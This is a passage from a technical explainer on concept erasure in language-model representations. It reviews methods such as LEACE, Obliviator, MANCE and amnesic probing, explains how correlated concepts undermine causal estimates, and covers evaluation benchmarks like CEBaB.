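Conditioning on a correlated property can also be a mistake. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors whose output stays the same when only Z changes. It shows that such a predictor may be independent of Z over all inputs or only among inputs with the same label, depending on how the data arose.

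In one of their examples, a movie review's text reflects the reviewer's star rating, and Z is the film's genre. A predictor that ignores genre should be independent of it among reviews with the same rating. In another example, Z is how positive a product review is, and the text influences the label, which is the number of readers who found the review helpful. If books attract both more praise and more helpful votes, and nothing else links praise to votes, a predictor that ignores Z should be independent of it over all reviews.

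Conditioning on votes would create a false association. A badly written review needs some other advantage to get as many votes as a well-written one, and being about a book is such an advantage. Among reviews with equal votes, the more positive ones would therefore tend to be worse written. By this reasoning, a collapsed lung is a suitable control because it helps produce the X-ray, but a property that results from the input may not be.

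*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that if changing Z does not change an output, the output is independent of Z given any valid adjustment set. Such a set of controls accounts for every non-causal link between Z and the output and excludes the steps by which Z affects the output. Leakage that remains after conditioning on such a set therefore proves that the removal failed.

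The absence of leakage proves much less. Fawkes and Evans show that no set of independences limits how often an output would change if Z changed. In one of their examples, the output is statistically independent of Z, yet changing Z always changes the output. The same is true of the earlier representation that records only whether two independent concepts match. Such a representation would pass every test for Z unless the analyst controlled for the other concept, and that concept's lack of correlation with Z gives no reason to do so.

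## Does removal against nonlinear readers solve the problem?

Removal against nonlinear readers only partly solves the problem. It can delete information about Z that linear methods such as LEACE leave behind. But if it makes the representation fully independent of Z, it must also distort or delete what the representation encodes about any concept correlated with Z. In a causal explanation, that damage is as much an error as failing to remove information about Z.

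### What independence requires

Nonlinear guardedness means that no reader, linear or nonlinear, can predict Z from E′ better than a constant guess. This requires E′ and Z to be statistically independent, so every value of E′ must be equally common among inputs with and without Z. Zero covariance requires only that the two groups have the same average E′.

Independence is also harder to verify. Checking for zero covariance takes one calculation for each number in the representation, but checking for independence means comparing the two groups under every possible function of E′. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that no finite sample allows this. A complicated enough function can separate the groups in a sample even if E′ and Z are independent. Researchers therefore search only among smooth functions and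 assume that one of them would detect any real trace of Z.

The linearly guarded number from the two-concept example, t = w − 0.6z, shows how a trace can escape a restricted search. It is 0.2 or −0.8 when Z is present and 0.8 or −0.2 when Z is absent. The average of t is zero in both groups, and the average of t² is 0.16 in both. A reader that computes a weighted sum of t and t² therefore can't beat a constant guess. But t³ averages −0.096 with Z and 0.096 without it, and 0.25t − t³ is positive exactly when Z is present. One more power of t is enough to recover Z for every input. (Figures for the two-concept example are again arithmetic from the set-up.)

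### Kernel erasure

The first nonlinear versions of the projection methods, published in 2022 and 2023, had this weakness. They used kernels, which are formulas for the similarity of two inputs. Each kernel corresponds to a set of functions of the representation, such as squares and products of its coordinates. Kernelized concept erasure applied the R-LACE method to these functions instead of the representation itself, and kSAL applied spectral attribute removal in the same way.

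Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against readers that are linear in the chosen functions. A reader with a different kernel, like the cubic reader above, or a nonlinear reader of the same functions may still recover the concept. Linear removal would guarantee independence only if the functions' values were approximately normally distributed, because zero covariance implies independence for jointly normal quantities. In their tests of kSAL and several other methods on BERT, the best of the older methods left readers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and whether BERT had been fine-tuned.

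### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses kernels to measure how strongly the edited representation still depends on Z. The measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n inputs as

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

K contains the similarity between each pair of representations, L contains the similarity between their values of Z, and H subtracts averages. The result is high if inputs with similar representations tend to have the same value of Z. For suitable kernels, the exact HSIC is zero only if the representation and Z are independent, but a low estimate from a sample does not prove independence.

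The method repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and Z. At the same time, the training rewards a high HSIC between the output and whatever should survive: the original representation, the current round's input and, if researchers have them, labels for a task.
2. Find smooth functions of the output that covary strongly with the things to be kept but not with Z. Their values become the input to the next round.

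Training one encoder in a single step did not work as well. The encoder stopped removing gender from BERT's representations of biographies while readers could still predict it better than chance.

Akbari and colleagues tested the result with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and counted only the most accurate of the ten. Deeper networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not find more information. Using both kinds of reader mattered because, after one single-step removal, the neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. Once the representation was compressed, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The removal had left the information in place, but in a form that made the networks hard to train.

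To see what removal costs, they erased race from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. They also varied how often race and sentiment went together in the data:

| Skew in the data | Sentiment accuracy before | Race readable at 65% | Race readable at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60:40 | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70:30 | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
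| 80:20 | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Removing race cost almost nothing when the two were uncorrelated. With the 80:20 skew, it removed most of the useful information about sentiment.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to skewed sampling, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. If the skew comes only from sampling, balanced data should prevent the loss. But if the concepts are correlated in the population, a better estimate won't prevent it. In the two-concept example, a prediction of W that is independent of Z is wrong for at least 30% of inputs.

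The loss also depends on the model. With representations from the language model DeepSeek and profession labels to guide the removal, Obliviator erased gender from biographies while losing only a little information about profession. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link. That can explain why one model loses more than another on the same biographies, but the correlation in the data sets a minimum loss for every model.

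### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive erasure, using entropy and mutual information, both measured in bits. The entropy H(E) is the uncertainty about which representation an input will have, and H(E | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the concept Z is known. The mutual information I(E′; Z) is how much information the erased representation E′ contains about Z, and is zero only if the two are independent.

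The paper defines perfect erasure as I(E′; Z) = 0 and proves that it implies

I(E′; E) ≤ H(E | Z).

The proof relies on E′ being computed from E alone, so E′ contains the same amount of information about E and Z together as it does about E. That amount is the sum of the information E′ contains about Z, which is zero, and the information it contains about E once Z is known, which is at most H(E | Z).

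In the two-concept example, H(E) is 1.72 bits and H(E | Z) is 0.72 bits. W alone carries 1 bit, so no perfectly erased representation can contain all of W.

For cases where some leakage is acceptable, the paper defines relaxed erasure, which reveals as little about Z as possible while keeping at least u bits about E. The leakage must be at least u − H(E | Z). The simple deletion (0, w) keeps 1 bit about E, so it must leak at least 0.28 bits, which is exactly how much W reveals about Z. This deletion, the correct counterfactual for a direct effect, therefore leaks the minimum possible for the information it keeps, even though it fails the test for perfect erasure.

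According to the paper, perfect erasure is possible whenever there are more possible representations than values of the concept. Keeping the full H(E | Z) bits as well is harder. For a finite set of representations, each occurring with only one value of Z, the paper hypothesizes that this limit can be reached if the groups of representations for each value have distributions that are "equal up to permutation". That is, the groups have the same list of probabilities, though possibly for different representations. An erasure function can then match each representation with an equally probable one in every other group and give them all the same output.

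The two-concept example meets these conditions. Inputs with Z have W in 80% of cases, and inputs without Z lack W in 80% of cases. Pairing the common cases with each other and the rare cases with each other produces an E′ that records only whether Z and W match. They match in 80% of inputs whether or not Z is present, so E′ is independent of Z, which makes the erasure perfect, and it keeps all of the permitted 0.72 bits. But E′ alone gives no information about W, because half of the matching inputs have W and half do not. A reader who knows W can use E′ to determine Z for every input, so conditional leakage is complete.

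This happens because the pairing depends only on probabilities, not on what the representations mean. If all the representations in each group are equally likely, any one-to-one pairing, even a random one, reaches the limit.

When the groups' distributions differ by more than a permutation, the paper's method maps each group onto a common distribution partly at random. This still erases the concept perfectly but loses some information. On synthetic data, the method reached the limit for equal distributions and fell short for unequal ones. INLP and LEACE left the concept readable, while two older nonlinear methods removed it along with much of the other information. On real word and text embeddings, where the distributions have to be estimated from samples, the method leaked less than the other nonlinear methods and kept about as much information.

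### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai and colleagues train an encoder to produce E′ and a decoder to rebuild the original representation from E′ and the value of Z. The loss is

L = mean‖E − decoder(E′, Z)‖² + λ HSIC(E′, Z).

Because the decoder receives Z separately, E′ needs to encode only the other information the decoder requires. This requires no task labels. Obliviator instead rewards a high HSIC between the old and new representations. Simai and colleagues object that HSIC can change when the information does not. For instance, multiplying every number in a representation by a tiny constant lowers its HSIC towards zero without losing information.

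The paper's main theorem assumes that Z and a factor U, which is independent of Z, together determine the representation, and that different combinations of the two give different representations. If reconstruction is perfect and E′ is independent of Z, then E′ keeps all the information about U, which is the most that any representation independent of Z can keep.

When concepts correlate, U can differ from "all the other concepts". In the two-concept example, W cannot be U because it is not independent of Z. The bit indicating whether the two concepts match is independent of Z, and together with Z it determines the whole representation. The theorem therefore applies with this bit as U, and the ideal encoder outputs the same bit as the perfect erasure function above.

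Researchers can also use the decoder to change a concept's value by giving it a different Z. In this example, the ideal decoder would preserve whether Z and W match, so switching Z would switch W as well. An input with both concepts would become an input with neither. A frozen classifier that outputs W would change its answer every time, so Z would appear to have the largest possible effect on the classifier even though the classifier does not use Z.

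A simulation by Simai and colleagues shows a milder version of this problem. They built representations from a concept with four values and three other numbers, one of which was correlated with the concept. After removal, new neural probes predicted the concept at close to chance accuracy, however strong the correlation was. The two uncorrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the correlated one became harder to recover as the correlation grew. When the researchers changed the concept's value, the average squared distance from the true counterfactual rose from 0.011 with no correlation to 0.206 at the maximum, compared with about 1.5 when the representation was left unchanged. Every change counted as successful when measured with a probe for the concept, so this test did not detect the growing error.

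On real biographies, the method kept more information about profession than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time:

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

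The readers in this comparison were neural networks with five hidden layers. Each was trained three times, and the best result was counted. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse. The Llama result is also well short of complete erasure.

The edited representation E′ cannot be put back into a frozen network directly because its 512 numbers are the wrong size, so researchers have to use the decoder's output instead. When Simai and colleagues did this at the last layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. It also rose sharply when they left the concept's value unchanged, so the cause was reconstruction error. They fixed this by adding only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the new and old values to the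 original representation. In one test, this lowered the toxicity score of the generated text from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose only to 3.81. Estimates of a concept's causal effect need the same precaution, because otherwise they would include the reconstruction error.

The toxicity experiments also tested a reader who knows how the edit works. An older method, which matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, lowered a new probe's accuracy for toxicity from 86.8% to 71.3%. Reversing the edit raised a probe's accuracy to 84.9%. Replacing representations with the decoder's output cannot be reversed in this way, and probes scored 77.1% in both tests. A text's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so lowering accuracy to chance (50%) would have required damaging information about the topic.

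### Keeping edits close to natural representations

Avitan and colleagues try to limit the damage to correlated concepts without knowing in advance which ones they are. Their method, MANCE, assumes that the representations of natural inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An edit that leaves this surface may damage other concepts, so each round of editing stays close to it:

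1. Find the natural representations nearest to the one being edited, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
2. Find the direction in which a nonlinear probe's prediction of Z changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those main directions. Directions with more natural variation get more weight.
3. Move the representation along the result by a small fraction of its average distance from its neighbours.

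The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then another linear projection, which reduces differences in covariance between inputs with and without Z.

Avitan and colleagues compared methods by how much of Z remained readable when they were allowed to lower accuracy on a control concept by only a fixed amount. The tests covered 13 language models and three concepts, 39 combinations in all. The table shows how far a new probe's accuracy for Z was above the baseline, in percentage points, with the number of combinations that stayed within the limit in brackets:

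| Allowed loss on the control | MANCE++ | Same method without the manifold | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) | 4.3 (39) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) | 4.0 (39) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) | 4.0 (39) |

Staying near the manifold seems to help, since the version without it removed less of Z and damaged the controls more often. The comparison with Obliviator is less clear, because in another table in the paper it stays within these limits for only 13 of the 39 combinations.

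Controls correlated with the removed concept were harder to preserve. With gender as Z and profession as the control, MANCE++ reached chance for 3 of the 13 models when the allowed loss was one point, and for 12 when it was five. In the CelebA photographs, the researchers removed each of 40 attributes and measured the damage to five others. MANCE++ stayed within a one-point limit for 39 attributes when the controls were those least correlated with the removed attribute, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. Obliviator stayed within the limit for 15 attributes with the least correlated controls and 2 with the most correlated.

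These results rest on one kind of reader, a small neural network, and the same kind failed to recover the information in Akbari and colleagues' single-step test. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed probe cannot guarantee that a concept is unrecoverable. They also chose the editing round that did best on the test data for each method, which tends to make the remaining leakage look smaller than it would be on new data.

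Staying close to natural representations may even make it harder to hold W fixed, because correlated concepts naturally vary together. If a representation's neighbours followed the pattern of the two-concept example, they would vary twice as much along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). Weighting these directions 2 to 1 would turn an edit along (1, 0), which changes only z, into one along (3, 1), which changes w a third as much as it changes z.

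The limit on control accuracy might not reveal such a change. A new probe can read W perfectly from w − 0.6z, so that representation would pass with no loss of accuracy, even though it changes the output of a frozen classifier that depends only on W. Unlike Obliviator, MANCE returns representations of the original size, so researchers could run the rest of the network on them and see how its output changes. Avitan and colleagues used only newly trained probes in their evaluation.

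## How can one test whether a removal supports the causal claim?

No single test is enough, because each detects a different error. New probes can show that part of Z survived, and tests on control concepts can show what else the removal damaged. To check the estimated effect, researchers need inputs for which they know the true effect, such as texts people have rewritten to change one concept.

### Did part of the concept survive?

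The basic test is to train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited representations and measure their accuracy on inputs not used to fit the removal or the probes. High accuracy is ambiguous when the removed concept Z correlates with another concept W, because the probe may be predicting Z from W.

Researchers who have labels for W can avoid this ambiguity by balancing the data, as Elazar and Goldberg did. In the two-concept example, they would keep a quarter of the inputs in which Z and W match and all the inputs in which they differ. The four combinations are then equally common, and W no longer helps to predict Z. On the balanced data, no probe can beat 50% with (0, w), the correct counterfactual, while a nonlinear probe is right every time with w − 0.6z. (Figures for this example are again arithmetic from the set-up.)

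Balancing discards 60% of the inputs here, and would discard 90% if the concepts matched in 95% of them. It also doesn't resolve the ambiguity for unlabelled controls.

### Did the removal damage anything else?

For control concepts, a probe trained before the removal is more informative than one trained afterward because, like the later layers of a frozen network, it can't adapt to the edit.

Probes for W only reveal damage to concepts that someone thought to label. Amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT, has two more general controls:

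- **Random directions.** They deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this did as much damage, they concluded that there was no evidence that BERT used the property.
- **Restored labels.** They attached a vector of 32 numbers to each edited representation, encoding the property's correct value, and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy returned, the missing property was enough to account for the loss.

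*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties, using LEACE and mean projection as well as INLP. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all other inputs to the average of the inputs with that label. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after deleting random directions in brackets. The intact model scored 94.1%.

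| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine-grained parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For fine-grained parts of speech, random deletion did much less damage than INLP in the original study but more in the repeat. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, which removed 765 directions in their experiment and 585 in the original. BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions, so both versions of the network barely worked, and comparing them reveals little about grammar.

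LEACE and mean projection did more damage than random deletion for all three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as evidence of a causal link between the properties and BERT's predictions. But these methods deleted only 12 to 45 directions, which makes the random control easy to pass. Deleting k random directions from a 768-dimensional space removes, on average, a share k/768 of a vector's squared length. For 12 directions that is 1.6%, so the control removes very little of the concepts that correlate with the property. A stricter control would remove another labelled concept with the same method, since that edit would be about as well targeted as the one under test.

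The estimated importance of a property also depends heavily on the method. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cost BERT 82 percentage points with INLP in the original study, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. (The new figures come from a single run.)

Restoring the labels worked better after the smaller edits. It raised accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for every property after LEACE or mean projection. After INLP removed grammatical relations, restoring the labels brought accuracy to 87.1% in the repeat and 73.8% in the original study. Some of these figures exceed 94.1% because the new prediction layer had extra information and training. When Elazar and colleagues attached labels to the unedited representations, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means about 97% or 98%.

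A rise in accuracy after a property is restored does not prove that the network had used that property. For example, a classifier might output W and ignore Z, and INLP might delete both concepts, lowering its accuracy from 100% to 50%. If researchers then restore Z and retrain the classifier, it can guess W from Z and reach 80%. Most of the loss seems to have come from Z, though none of it did. The problem is worse after LEACE, because a retrained classifier can add 0.6z to w − 0.6z and recover w exactly. In the INLP case, restoring W in the same way would expose the error, since accuracy would return to 100%.

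A network's mistakes can also help identify what it lost. When Elazar and colleagues hid words from BERT and removed information about coarse parts of speech, its accuracy in predicting the hidden words fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such errors if BERT no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the gap. It is less clear that the loss of part of speech itself caused them, because conjunctions and articles are also short and very common, and the removal may have damaged information about word length or frequency.

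*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns the requirements into two tests. After one concept is removed, a probe should no longer find it but should still find the others. The network should also fail at tasks that need the removed concept and do as well as before at the rest. The paper applies INLP to image networks that had learned to recognise 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The networks passed the probe test, but the paper reports failures on the behavioural test. The probe result has limited relevance to correlated concepts, because every combination was equally common in the training images. INLP therefore could not rely on correlations between concepts, and removing one concept was unlikely to damage the others.

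Regenerating a language model's text with the same random draws, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, can reveal damage without a list of controls. They found side effects both after editing representations and after knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to change a particular fact.

### Measuring both errors together

A removal can leave traces of Z or damage the control concepts, and it can avoid either error by committing the other. Leaving the representation unchanged preserves every control concept, and setting it all to zero removes every trace of Z. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores both errors and combines the two scores.

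Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing the right verb form. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the missing verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. Z is the number (singular or plural) of the subject, and W is the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". They trained probes for Z and W on unedited representations of sentences they had selected to make the two independent. They then applied these probes to edited representations of other sentences.

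For a concept with two values, let p be the probability that the probe for Z gives to "plural" after a removal. Then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − ½|.

This is 1 if the probe is undecided and 0 if it is certain. For a method that switches the value of Z instead of removing it, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity measures how little the probe for W changes its answer:

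selectivity = 1 − (change in probability / largest possible change).

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. At BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the results were:

| Method | What it does to Z | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
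| AlterRep | Switches it, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Switches it, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Switches it, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes each representation to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. The three nonlinear methods change the representation along the gradient of a neural probe until the probe predicts the other value. Stronger settings generally made the edits more complete and less selective. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers and AlterRep in the last three, while the two removal methods were the least reliable at almost every layer.

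That ranking needs some caution, because completeness depends on the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. INLP's score of 0.33 means that the probe gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. A probe that gave "plural" that probability for every sentence would get the same score, even though its output would contain no information about Z. Canby and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which is that their probes were trained only on representations of singular and plural subjects, so a representation that is neither may be too unfamiliar for them to classify reliably.

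The same problem could affect BERT itself, not just the measurement. Its later layers were not trained on such representations either, so they might also treat a removed value as "plural". An estimate of Z's effect would then compare the original input with an arbitrary alternative. Switching the value instead of removing it avoids this problem.

In the two-concept example, these scores correctly rank (0, w) above LEACE's (0, w − 0.6z). A probe for Z trained on independent concepts uses only z, so after either removal it gives Z's possible values equal probability, and completeness is 1. Selectivity is also 1 for (0, w), but about 0.81 for LEACE if the probe for W originally gave the correct value a probability of 90%. However, a probe trained before the removal would not detect the nonlinear trace of Z in w − 0.6z, so this test cannot replace probes trained after the removal.

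*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to larger models, including Llama 3 8B. Its proposed method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD in all but one set of tests. All four methods change a concept's value rather than removing it, so the results do not show how well removal works in these models.

### Comparing the estimate with a known effect

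A removal could score well on both measures and still give the wrong effect, for example because it damaged a concept that nobody tested. The most direct check is to change the concept in the input and see how the model's output changes. In *CEBaB*, Abraham et al. (2022) built a dataset for this from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They asked people to rewrite each review to change its opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. In one example, excellent lobster becomes terrible lobster, but the decor is still excellent and the waiter still rude. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

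The benchmark scores an explanation method by how far its estimates are from the changes in the model's output:

error = mean over pairs of distance(f(edited) − f(original), estimated effect).

Here f gives the model's output, a list of scores for one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues use three distances, which compare the two effects by direction, size, or both.

Reviews can also leave an aspect unmentioned, so one can measure the true effect of deleting an opinion as well as of replacing it. When editors changed the opinion of the food from negative to positive, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average. Deleting a negative opinion raised it by 1.00, and deleting a positive one lowered it by 0.82. Deletion thus had about half the effect of replacement, as in the two-concept example.

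Abraham and colleagues compared INLP, CausaLM and several other methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of changing the food from good to bad, the baseline finds another review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the second. In the main test, on BERT, no method beat this baseline on any of the three distances. INLP matched it on direction but not on size. CausaLM did not match it on any, although its estimates had been close to the true effects in its developers' experiments.

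The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which is given the concept's new value, while INLP and CausaLM can only estimate what happens when an aspect becomes unmentioned. According to the dataset's counts, about 39% of its pairs differ by a switch between positive and negative, which these methods cannot represent. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that CausaLM may have done worse because it trains a new model, whereas INLP and the baseline use the original.

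The baseline's success makes sense if correlated concepts are a large part of the problem, because it holds them fixed by choosing reviews with the same labels for them. In the two-concept example, comparing inputs that differ in Z but share W correctly gives an effect of 1 for a classifier that outputs Z and 0 for one that outputs W. But like conditional removal, the baseline requires labels for every relevant control and enough examples of each combination.

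*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) argues that human rewrites are costly and only approximate true counterfactuals. Its benchmark starts from an explicit causal model of how a text comes about. The researchers change one concept, let the change spread to the concepts it influences, and have a language model write the new text. The benchmark therefore seems to measure total effects, while CEBaB measures direct effects because its editors held the other aspects fixed. A method could be accurate on one benchmark and fail on the other even if the removal itself worked. In tests on five models, explanation methods still had substantial room for improvement.

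### Learning from counterfactual pairs

Pairs of original and edited texts can also train an explanation method. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a second network, the proxy, to predict how the original model would respond if a concept had a different value. The proxy starts as a copy of the original model N and learns from two losses:

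L_mimic = CE(N(x), P(x))

L_counterfactual = CE(N(x̃), P(x; "food is negative"))

P is the proxy, x is a review, x̃ is the same review with the food opinion changed to negative, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two sets of predictions. The first loss trains the proxy to match N's predictions on ordinary reviews. The second trains it to predict N's output for the edited review from only the original review and a special token that represents the change. After training, the proxy can estimate the effect of a change without an edited review.

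In a second version, Wu and colleagues reserve part of the proxy's hidden representation for each concept, such as 192 numbers in BERT's tenth layer, instead of using a special token. To make the opinion of the food negative, they run the proxy on another review with bad food and copy the 192 numbers for food into its run on the original review. They then train the proxy to produce N's output for the edited text. The copied numbers are the proxy's only information about the change, so it has to store the relevant information about the food in them.

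Both versions had lower errors on CEBaB than all earlier methods. For BERT, the lowest earlier error on the distance that combines direction and size was 0.74. The version with special tokens had an error of 0.45 when trained on human-written pairs, and 0.63 when trained on pairs that Wu and colleagues made by matching the labels of existing reviews, as the baseline does. Extra data alone does not explain the gain, because adding the human-written texts to an older method's training data lowered its error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

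Rewriting the input automatically worked almost as well. Wu and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write the edited reviews, using human-written pairs as examples, and then ran N on them. When N was GPT-2, this method had an error of 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy with reserved numbers. It did better than that proxy when N was an LSTM, an older type of network, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.54.

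These methods avoid recovery because they do not remove anything. They need either edited texts or labels for all the relevant concepts, and the proxy's advantage may be smaller on texts unlike its training data. A proxy can predict that N's rating would fall if the food were bad, but its reserved numbers come from its own training and do not show where N represents the food. To learn how N uses a particular representation, researchers still have to intervene on N itself. They can then use counterfactual pairs to check whether the intervention changes N's output by the right amount.
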